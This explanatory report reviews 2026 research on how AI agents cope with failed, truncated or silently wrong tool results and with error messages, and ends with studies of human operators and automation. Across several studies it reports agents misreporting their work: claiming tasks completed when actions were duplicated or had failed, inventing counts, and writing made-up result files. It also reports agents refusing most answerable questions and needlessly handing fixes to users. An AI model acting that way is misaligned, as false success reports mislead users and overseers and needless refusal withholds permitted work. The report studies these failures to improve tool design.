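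If the agent has no key, no condition and no conclusive check, it can ask a person. One service in Li's sandbox had no way to list past posts, so agents couldn't check whether a post had gone out. Leading models asked the on-call operator in 87% of the faulty episodes, and duplicates occurred in 13%. For writes that agents could check, the duplicate rate was about 30%, because they trusted reads that missed late requests. The simulated operator could see the true state of every failed write, but a real colleague might not be able to.

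An operator can help only if someone knows that an action is in doubt. Li's agents had to end each task with a status and a list of any operations they were unsure about. His main experiment had 1,279 episodes with a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A manager reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

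## Do agents notice results that are incomplete or wrong?

A silent failure is a tool call that looks successful although its effect or its data is missing, partial or wrong. For example, a server may return status 200 and a list that is missing most of its records or answers a different question. Unlike a timeout, this response gives the agent no sign that something went wrong. Experiments from 2026 show that agents miss many silent failures and often pass on a result even after questioning it.

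### How a normal-looking result can mislead

Each result below has a valid format and a success code.

| What the agent receives | What happened | What the agent may wrongly report |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 1,000 samples | The server stopped at its page limit, and 9,000 more match | "There are 1,000 samples" |
| A count of 160,884 people | The server ignored the filter for company size | "160,884 people work at companies of this size" |
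| `"allergies": null` | The tool never loaded the allergy record | "The patient has no allergies" |
| An empty list | The database failed, and the tool's code returned `[]` instead of an error | "You have no open orders" |
| A price of €80 | The tool returned last month's copy, without a date | "The price is €80" |

The first row follows an example from *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), in which a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". The harm depends on the question. A count is wrong by a factor of ten. An average may be nearly right if the 1,000 records are a random selection, but servers usually return records in some order, such as oldest first.

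Claims that something doesn't exist are especially risky. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 samples come from Peru. A random selection of 1,000 has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing all 20. If the server sorts by country, the first 1,000 samples may end at Austria, and the agent will report that there are none from Peru. Getting exactly 1,000 samples is a clue that there are more, and the agent could request a second page. But if the harness then shortens the list to 37 rows to save space, the agent won't see that the server returned exactly 1,000.

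Real services behave this way. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public APIs. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the query without it, with status 200 and no warning. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. The error was much harder to spot at iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, because the wrong count was less than twice the right one. Of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

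An unrecognised search term can also produce a false zero. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The term `vp` returned 28,417 people and `vice_president` returned none. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the server dropped the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search without that filter.

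The same study had twelve models search by department. The tool's description gave one example, "executive", but the service accepted at least 17 other terms. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. One model tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity" and got zero results each time, because the accepted term was `it`. Across 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another term in 11 and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94, it told the user that no such people existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12% it invented a figure.

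Listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description cut the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach these databases, but they published the calls and transcripts.

### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools that connects AI agents to scientific databases. An AI coding agent compared the websites, documentation and program interfaces of 63 tools, listed suspected faults, and then wrote queries to test for those faults. Two of the researchers checked 15 tools by hand, covering 198 test cases, and confirmed 91 failures.

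Of the 91 problems, 52 arose in the databases' APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that turns an API into a tool for the agent. The remaining 14 came from the database itself or the agent's interpretation, or had no clear origin. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. AMPSphere's website, for example, shows how likely a peptide is to kill microbes, but its API leaves this out. For BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, the API returns measures of genome quality, but the wrapper drops them. An agent could then recommend a poor-quality genome without any sign that a quality score exists.

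Every test case began with a suspected fault, so 91 of 198 reflects how often the suspicions were right, not how often scientific tools fail. Singh and colleagues first say they picked the 15 tools for their documented faults, but later say they picked them at random. Some of the 91 are missing features, such as an analysis that the KEGG website offers but its API doesn't. A missing feature limits what an agent can do, but it misleads people only if the agent claims to have run the analysis.

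The agent in the audit generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention silent ones, such as a list that the wrapper had probably cut short. This matches the experiments below, but Singh and colleagues only observed the pattern and didn't count the cases.

### Gray failure

In several of these cases, a person using the website would have seen what the agent was missing. Engineers who run large computer systems call a similar problem gray failure, which Huang and colleagues described in 2017. In a gray failure, a system looks healthy to some observers and unhealthy to others.

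Suppose a shop stores its orders on five servers and one stops responding. A monitoring program requests the front page, gets status 200 and records the shop as healthy. Most customers still see their orders, but those whose orders were on the failed server see an empty list. A customer who bought a lamp yesterday knows that the list is wrong, but an agent that looks up her orders gets the same empty list and doesn't know she bought anything.

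Dip and colleagues simulated a similar fault, in which a search missed one part of a catalogue. The count was wrong in 20 of 36 tasks, so a tester who tried only one of the other 16 would have found nothing wrong.

An agent or a harness can sometimes get a second view by asking the question another way. Suppose a catalogue has 100 tumour samples, of which 70 passed quality control and 30 didn't. The harness can ask for the tumour samples that passed, those that didn't, and all of them. If the server applies its filters correctly, the first two counts add up to the third:

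70 + 30 = 100.

If the server ignores the quality filter, all three queries return 100, and 100 + 100 ≠ 100. This shows that the result is wrong, even though the harness has no correct answer to compare it with. Dip and colleagues built such a check for their experiments. It can't catch faults that leave the three results consistent with each other, such as a server answering all three queries from last month's copy of the data.

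### Visible errors and plausible values

In *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues gave language models a broken calculator, and the models often accepted its wrong answers. Four studies from autumn 2026 compare how newer agents handle visible errors and wrong results that look normal.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials with simulated tools, such as a file system and a travel booking service. In some trials a tool returned an error, and in others it returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replayed e-commerce workflows from a company's platform up to a chosen step, inserted either a failure or a plausible wrong value, and let ten models continue from there.

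In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned, such as a partial result or a refusal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look up single values, such as an account balance, with tools that never returned a usable one. Some tools returned the status "error" and others "ok".

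| Study | What the researchers counted | Visible error | No error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The agent treated the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent identified a problem and tried to fix it | 47–59%, depending on the model | 21–34%, depending on the model |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact | 16.0% | 35.2% |
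| Sethi and colleagues | The agent gave an unsupported value or a false excuse | 0% | 3.5–45.3%, depending on the fault |

The rows measure different things, so their percentages aren't comparable with one another. Within each row, agents did worse when nothing marked the fault.

Even Kraishan's 58.8% overstates how well the agents detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. If 50 out of 1,000 results were wrong, an agent with these rates would question 29 of the wrong ones and 255 of the 950 right ones, so nine out of ten of its doubts would be false alarms. Some of the false alarms in the trials may be scoring errors, since a language model judged whether each agent had reported a problem, and it agreed with a human in 86% of the trials that both assessed.

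Truncation misled agents far more in one study than in another. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the result broke off before the requested value, and only 3.5% of answers were dishonest. In the main experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, partial results led to a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate of their nine fault types. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The studies probably differ because the first kind of truncation leaves a visible gap where the answer should be, while the second leaves enough rows to calculate an answer. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but this agent added up its rows correctly and mistakenly treated them as the whole table.

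Agents can also misreport a failure when the page they are viewing contains evidence of it. One developer gave browser agents four tasks and had a program check the final page against a success condition that the agents never saw. Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b each attempted every task 20 times, for 160 runs in total. The agent failed but reported success in 91 runs, and it never correctly reported a failure. Five runs hit the step limit without a conclusion.

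Both models always completed the simplest task, logging in to a website. The developer then repeated the task with Mistral Small but ended the session halfway through, so that the login page came back. The agent reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed a subtler failure in the same login task. In 34 of 89 runs, it logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as evidence of success, and then clicked it, logging itself out. In one of these runs, it finally reported that the "Login" link showed a successful login. After the developer moved the "Logout" link from first to fourth place on the page, the failure did not occur in 26 further runs, though the agent may still not have recognised when it was finished. Nobody else has repeated the experiment, and the company that hosted the model has since withdrawn it.

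### Agents pass on results they have questioned

Agents often notice a problem but don't replace the wrong data. In the e-commerce test, agents could call the tool again and get correct data, but in 57.8% of the runs in which they noticed a problem, the latest value they had from that tool was still wrong. Agents that noticed a problem completed the task in 65.5% of runs when they called the tool again and in 38.7% when they didn't.

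In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results to support a plausible wrong answer. The 14 models they tested gave that answer in 68.0% of cases where the false content appeared. Without a search, all 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. Some models wrote doubts about a result, and even the right answer, in their reasoning, but still gave the false answer without a warning.

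Dip and colleagues tested whether a warning from outside the model would help. Their agents had to count matching records in a catalogue of 400. The catalogue returned only a number, and a hidden fault made that number unreliable every time. Seven open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, reported a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. The researchers then had the harness run the adding-up check and act on it in three ways:

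| What the harness did when the check failed | Runs with a wrong count |
|---|---|
| Attached a warning to the number | 70.1% |
| Attached a warning, with a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the number and accepted only counts that passed the check | 1.7% |

The warning alone changed little, apparently because the models treated the task as requiring a number. Allowing them to give no number helped some models much more than others, with wrong answers ranging from 0% to 59%. Withholding the number reduced wrong answers for every model, but mostly replaced them with no answer. Agents gave the right count in 2.4% of the faulty runs, down from 16.4% without the check.

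Instructions to be careful worked best when the result itself contained evidence of the fault. Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to declare whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered. Many of the results the model received were visibly unusable, with "[REDACTED]" or a string of symbols where the value should have been. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value. This cut wrong answers after a refused file access from 15% to 6%, but after partial results the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table doesn't recognize that the instruction applies to its answer.

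Kraishan's results are a partial exception. Some of the wrong values contained clues, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, but telling the models to check every result made no measurable difference. He tried only one wording of this instruction, on two related models.

### Do better models close the gap?

Better models help most when they can compare a result with other information. In the e-commerce test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept about 52% of their normal success rate when a value was silently wrong, compared with 39% for the open-weight models. The first two may have been better at using the surrounding context. For example, if earlier results show that a user mainly watches local football videos, an agent can suspect a mistake when a tool lists her main interest as "blockchain".

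This advantage is limited. When Yang and colleagues ran their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, all four still adopted the false answer about half the time. They switched to the false answer on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without a search.

When the catalogue returns only a number, even a strong model has little evidence that the number is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than the 74.0% average for the open-weight models. Sol may have been better at sending the query and reporting the result, since it was right in 98.6% of runs without a fault, compared with 84.9% for the open-weight models. But Sol made much better use of evidence. When the harness added a warning, Sol's wrong answers fell to 11.3%, while those of GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, rose slightly from 59.0% to 63.2%.

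Telling the models to run the check themselves made them too cautious. Across the three GPT-5.6 models in the test, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The models seem to have refused most questions, including those where the tool had returned the right number.

Greater ability can even increase an agent's reliance on a tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) examines agents that consult a graph neural network, a program trained to make predictions about linked data such as papers that cite one another. It reports that stronger models adopted the network's output more completely, even where they could have found a better answer by other means. The network's prediction differs from a faulty database result, but the agent has to make a similar judgement about when to trust it.

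The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents handle incomplete or wrong results is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, wrong answers after partial results rose from 38% to 52%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. The first study removed written reasoning from the same agents, while the second compared separately trained models. Kraishan also counted only what an agent wrote after a result, so a model that noticed a fault while reasoning privately but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

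The newest models in these experiments are from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 generations. Later models may notice more, but they will still need evidence that a result is incomplete or wrong. For example, a price of €80 looks the same whether the tool fetched it today or last month. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because an agent can't recognise one without an earlier record or a date.

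## Do more detailed error messages help agents recover?

Agents handle visible errors better than silent ones, but they still have to work out what to do next. More detail in the error message can help, depending on the kind of detail. In experiments from 2026, some kinds more than doubled an agent's success rate, while one common kind made agents do worse than a bare "Operation failed" message.

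### The parts of an error message

Suppose an agent tries to open a support ticket after its login has expired. The error message can contain up to three kinds of information:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| That the call failed | "Operation failed." |
| Why it failed | "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." |
| What to do next | "Call ticket_login first." |

The tool detects the cause of an error, so its developer can usually state that cause correctly in the message. A suggested next step is advice, and its value depends on the reader. For example, "Restart the server" helps an administrator but not a customer.

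Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, splits the errors it returns to agents into one part that covers what happened and another that covers what the agent should do. Separate fields indicate whether a retry can work, how long to wait and whether the website's owner has to act.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) recommends error messages with "specific and actionable improvements" instead of opaque codes. It doesn't discuss whether the agent can carry out those improvements.

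### Instructions written for developers

Many MCP servers pass an agent's requests on to web services built for human programmers, and their error messages are still written for them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined the source code of 150 popular servers on GitHub. They collected 3,001 error messages from up to 30 places per server where a failing tool returns text to the model.

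Nearly all the messages stated the cause, and 949 also included a next step. About half of those steps (477) were correct only under conditions the server can't detect, such as the caller having a terminal or certain permissions. OpenAI's Codex classified the messages, so the counts may contain errors.

The mismatch was greatest for login problems. Of the 67 next steps for credential errors, 62 were instructions to run a terminal command, change a configuration or open a web page. One example was "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth". A programmer or a coding agent with a terminal can do that in seconds, but an agent in a chat application may have only the server's own tools, and the server receives the same request from all three.

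For rate-limit errors, which occur when a caller sends too many requests in a given period, 20 of the 30 next steps were instructions to wait and retry, but none of those 20 specified which call to repeat.

### Six messages for the same failure

Xu and Wu then tested how such messages affect agents. They used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which agents operate simulated services such as a ticket desk. They replayed each task up to a chosen call, made that call fail and saved the state of the services. An agent then received one of six error messages and continued from the saved state, making up to eight tool calls. It counted as recovered if the services ended in the correct state.

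There were 168 of these scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. Five OpenAI models attempted each one three times with each text, for 15,120 trials. The agents could call only the tools of the simulated services and had no terminal, browser or clock.

In the scenarios with expired credentials, the agent had logged in earlier in the conversation, so its context contained the login details. It also had a login tool. The texts below come from one scenario, and the recovery rates are averages over all 24 scenarios and five models.

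| Error text | Recovery |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% |
| The cause alone | 82% |
| The cause and "Please re-authorize to continue." | 84% |
| The cause and "Call ticket_login first." | 84% |
| The cause and "Call close_ticket first." (wrong) | 81% |
| The cause and "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" | 45% |

Stating the cause of the error raised recovery by 21 percentage points. Adding the terminal command then lowered it by 37 points, below the rate for a message with no explanation, and more than half of the trials with the command ended without a repair. Naming the login tool gave about the same result as stating the cause alone, so most agents could already work out that they needed to log in again.

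The wrong instruction to close a ticket did little damage, probably because that call would also fail without a login and the agent could then try something else. An agent without a terminal, however, can't learn anything by trying a terminal command.

The other six failure types gave these recovery rates, in percent:

| Error text | Wrong unit or format | Missing required field | Wrong tool | Nonexistent resource | Missing permission | Rate limit |
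|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 83 | 86 | 80 | 98 | 0 | 59 |
| Cause alone | 79 | 88 | 81 | 98 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct step, wording 1 | 82 | 88 | 82 | 97 | 28 | 6 |
| Correct step, wording 2 | 82 | 88 | 81 | 97 | 53 | 88 |
| Wrong step the agent could take | 81 | 87 | 81 | 99 | 0 | 66 |
| Step the agent couldn't take | 81 | 86 | 81 | 98 | 0 | 8 |

The error message made almost no difference in the first four columns, where the mistake was in the agent's call. If the call gives a fuel amount as "40 gallons" where the tool needs a number, the agent can find the mistake by rereading the call. However, Xu and Wu planted these mistakes, and a model may find it harder to correct one it made itself, as with the models that never found an accepted search term for a department.

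When a permission was missing, agents had to log in again to recover. They never recovered when the error message stated only the cause, but they recovered in 53% of trials when it named the login tool. In practice, a missing permission may also mean that somebody doesn't want the agent to take that action, in which case the agent is right to stop.

### Why naming the call helped with rate limits

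After rate limit errors, agents recovered far more often when the message was "Operation failed." (59%) than when it accurately stated the cause (5%). Without an explanation, many agents tried again, which worked because the simulated service accepted a repeated call immediately. When agents knew about the limit, they nearly always ended the turn, which is reasonable for an agent that has no clock and can't wait.

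Adding "Wait before retrying." barely changed recovery, which was 6%. A message such as "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again" raised it to 88%. Even a message that named the wrong tool for the next step gave 66%, because it kept the agent working and the agent then repeated the failed call.

These results show that agents will repeat a call if the error message names it, but the test didn't require them to wait first. A real service might reject an immediate repeat, so the harness would have to enforce a delay.

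### Why the largest model lost the most

The terminal command reduced recovery from expired credentials for all five models, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Cause alone | With the terminal command | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 |

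GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models, failed to make the repair in 68 of its 72 trials with the command. In 48 of those, its final message left the repair to the user, for example by asking the user to sign in, even though the login tool was in its tool list throughout.

Xu and Wu call this literal compliance. An older model tends to ignore an instruction it can't follow and work out what the task needs. Astra seems to treat the instruction as the required fix. It can't run the command, so it hands the job to the user.

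OpenAI's description of the model fits this explanation. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question and more sensitive to instructions in its context. Unclear guidance in a file can make it pause early, so OpenAI recommends that developers check the files their agent reads for such guidance. But developers can't do this for error messages from other people's servers.

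The explanation is plausible but untested. The five models differ in many ways, and Xu and Wu didn't try the prompts that OpenAI suggests for making Astra more persistent. The command in their example was also for a Reddit program, although the failed call was to a ticket service, so a careful model might stop because the instruction looks out of place. All five models come from one developer, so it isn't clear that capable models in general behave like Astra.

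### Rewriting the instruction or deleting it

A server's developer can replace the terminal command with the name of a login tool only if the server has one. Among the next steps for credential errors, 62 required a command, a configuration change or a web page, and the server had a tool that could make the repair for just 12 of them. For the other 50, an agent with no terminal or other way to make the repair should pass the instruction on to someone who can.

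People who build agents can't edit other developers' servers, but they can filter the error messages those servers return. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence about what to do next before the agent read the error. For messages that included the terminal command, recovery from expired credentials rose from 45% to 82%. Where the deleted advice had been correct, recovery fell by less than two percentage points. Filtering all 949 survey messages that suggested a next step cost nine cents.

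The filter suits failures that the agent can repair once it knows the cause. For a rate limit, it would delete the name of the call to repeat, which accounted for nearly all the difference. It would also delete a terminal command that the user needs, so the agent could report that it isn't logged in but couldn't explain how to fix this.

### More detail about errors in code

Designers of programming languages usually keep error messages short because people skim long ones. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) tested whether more detailed messages help AI agents. They made six copies of each of ten short programs and put one type error in each copy. A type error is a mismatch between kinds of data, such as subtracting a number from a list.

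An agent using Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 14 billion parameters, tried to repair each copy ten times with each of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback on the error | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Failed tests only, with no type checking | 33.5% |
| The two conflicting types, usually without a location | 41.7% |
| The types and the place where the checker found the conflict | 47.8% |
| The types and every expression involved in the conflict | 52.8% |

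The agent usually succeeded on its first edit or not at all, so the extra detail seems to have improved its first guess. A full list may have helped because it is more likely to include the real mistake than the reported location, which was often wrong. The reported location matched the line with the mistake in 39 of the 60 copies, and in others it was up to 44 lines away. However, Krishnamurthi and Flatt saw no obvious link between this distance and the agent's success.

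The longest feedback was less useful than a shorter kind. The agent read an average of about 11,400 tokens per trial when it received only the failed tests, compared with 7,400 when it received the full list of expressions. The type error identifies the conflict directly, while a long test log shows many symptoms of one mistake.

Extra detail also hurt in some cases. For one program, which keeps data in a sorted tree, the agent succeeded in 44 of 60 repair attempts when it saw only the conflicting types, and in 29 when it saw every expression. The longer list may have given it more places to make a wrong edit.

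A stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gained little from more detail. It repaired 92.8% of the programs when given only the failed tests and 95.7% when given the full list. When the researchers replaced every name in the programs with a meaningless one, those rates fell to 62.8% and 69.7%. The model repaired only 54.0% of these renamed programs when given the bare type conflict, fewer than with the failed tests.

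*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) compared models with and without access to a compiler's error messages. Access raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. But the models with access had five attempts and the others only one, so the extra attempts may explain some of the gain. The models fixed simple errors, such as an undeclared name, but struggled when a message contained several errors.

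### Listing the valid alternatives

Telling an agent where an error is may not help much if the agent doesn't know what would be correct there. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested error locations and lists of valid commands separately in 50 small text adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, a program checked it, and the model had at most four attempts. In one game, the plan included opening a chest that was already open. The most detailed feedback identified the bad command and listed up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point, including taking a spork from the chest.

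| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen 14B | Games won by Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| The location and the rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Both of these and the valid commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Nearly all the improvement came from listing the valid commands. In a subset of 15 games, agents given the original message, which lacked the list, won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

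The list makes these games much easier, since each quest takes only two steps and the answer may be among the 12 commands. A real tool can offer a similar list for a field with a few accepted values, such as an order's status, but not for the contents of a file. The checking program must also detect a fault before it can report it. In a separate coding test, one answer passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, so the model received no error message.

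### Structured diagnostics on a limited budget

Ray and Goyal's models didn't win more games when the same information came in labelled fields instead of prose. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, compared three interfaces to the same tools, varying the format of the tool descriptions as well as the errors. The first described the tools in prose. The second used JSON Schema, a machine-readable format that lists each argument with its type and accepted values. The third used the same schemas and also returned diagnostics that identified the faulty field in an invalid call.

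The agent had to solve eight debugging tasks, for example by searching logs or correcting a settings file. It had a budget of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps, and the researchers repeated each combination three times. They excluded 12 runs that timed out, which left 276.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
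| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced invalid calls by 31%, but the agent made about two more unhelpful calls per run. The schemas helped it format calls correctly but not decide what to request. Adding diagnostics to the schemas did not improve any of these measures.

This is weak evidence against diagnostics. The only model tested was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, which solved no task under any condition, so the test couldn't show whether diagnostics help an agent finish its work. The results for the two schema conditions also match to two decimal places, which is odd because the agent made several invalid calls per run, and different error messages would normally change at least some of what it did next. Sigdel and Baral planned to compare three levels of diagnostic detail, but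 their results don't include that comparison.

### When the wording isn't the problem

Very small models may repeat a failed call no matter how clear the error message is. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models were given four possible calls, their probability of choosing the one that fails rose from 0.06 before they tried it to 0.54 after they saw it fail.

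When Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the effect remained. The models were mainly copying the text of the call from their context. Telling them not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing its exact text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. The much larger models in Xu and Wu's experiment more often had the opposite problem and gave up too early.

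The position of the advice matters for larger models too. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by adding one sentence of advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. The advice often worked better in a new message after the failed call than inside the tool result. In one version, the harness deleted the failed call and put the advice in its place. Llama 3.3 70B then stopped after 2% of the errors it couldn't fix, compared with 95% without advice. When the harness kept the failed call and added the same advice after it, the model stopped every time.

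Correct advice also prevented some invented results. In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. Without advice, the agent wrote a made-up result file in 5 of 12 runs. When advised that it couldn't fix the problem and should tell the user, it reported the refusal in all 12.

The software that added the advice had to guess the type of error from the message. On one benchmark, it gave correct advice for only 29.8% of the visible errors and wrong advice for 3.9%. The advice still raised the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, but a version that knew the exact type of each fault raised it by another 17 to 19. Wrong advice could lead an agent to repeat a payment.

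### Which details help

The most useful details were facts the agent needed and couldn't easily find, such as that its session had expired or which commands a game would accept. Explaining a mistake made little difference when the agent could see it in its own call. Advice helped when the agent could follow it, but did harm when only another reader could.

This makes it hard to write one message for every reader. A combined message would give each reader a possible next step: "The session has expired. Call `ticket_login`, or ask the user to run `--auth` in a terminal." Xu and Wu didn't test a message like this, so it's unclear whether Astra would use the login tool or still hand the job to the user.

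## What does research on human operators say about silent machines?

Like AI agents, people who run power plants, fly airliners or look after intensive-care patients have to judge from a few signals what a machine has done. Decades of research on these operators give reasons for machines to report both more and less, since some operators missed problems that nothing brought to their attention and others stopped responding to signals that were usually wrong.

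### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It then failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its October 1979 report that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators relied on the light, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

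The shop's lock that always returns "OK" has the same fault, since it confirms the command, not the bolt's position. A similar problem occurred elsewhere on the panel. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the emergency pumps supplying the steam generators were running. A closed valve on each pipe was blocking the water, but he didn't notice the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights.

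The operators also feared that the cooling system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency supply to the reactor from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. According to the Commission, the full flow would have prevented damage to the core even with the relief valve stuck open.

The light was one of several causes of the accident. The Commission also found poor training, inadequate emergency procedures and other signs of the leak that the operators didn't act on. The operators had too little information about the valve, yet more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

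A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The plant was running at 9% power, and the leak did no serious harm. It ended after about 20 minutes, when a second valve on the same line was closed. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do in such a case.

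### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) argued that automation usually worked well under normal conditions but gave the people in charge too little feedback, so they were unprepared when it reached its limits. He disagreed with the many people who, by the 1980s, blamed automation itself for accidents in aircraft and factories.

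His main example is a China Airlines flight in 1985. The outer right engine of a Boeing 747 slowly lost power, which would have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot corrected for this until it no longer could. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. Both arrangements are automatic from the captain's point of view, but a first officer who had to steer harder and harder to the left would probably have mentioned it.

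A second case supports this. In 1987, the crew of a three-engine airliner reported a fuel leak that their autopilot had been hiding by correcting for the uneven weight. The flight engineer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing from another. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. He reported fuel streaming from the wing.

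Norman's third case, which involves no automation, is the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied, so his silence didn't indicate that anything was wrong. An empty result from a tool that never prints anything is uninformative for the same reason.

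The two autopilots did technically provide feedback. They steered by turning the same control wheels that the pilots used, so anyone could have seen that the wheel was off-centre. Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a flight simulator, and the flight engineer also missed the wheel's position, although he had read the report of the original incident.

Norman also explains why designers leave feedback out. An automatic control can work without reporting anything, and the designer's job is finished once it works. Someone who writes a command-line program is in much the same position.

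Norman's argument rests on three cases and a thought experiment, so it can't show how many accidents better feedback would prevent. He also admits that nobody knew how to provide such feedback well. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report unusual steering, but the next fault would involve a different system. Norman warns against adding an alarm to every instrument.

### Automation surprises and mode errors

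Woods and Sarter spent much of the 1990s studying how pilots work with automated flight systems. With their colleague Billings, they used the term automation surprise for a situation in which the system does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something the crew did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide:

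- The system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- The crew has gaps in its understanding of how the system behaves in different situations.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Crews usually discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behavior, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. Finding out this way can leave little time to recover.

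Many surprises begin with a mode error. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine interprets its inputs, and a mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. Woods and Sarter stress that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. Some systems also change modes by themselves, which makes the current mode harder to track.

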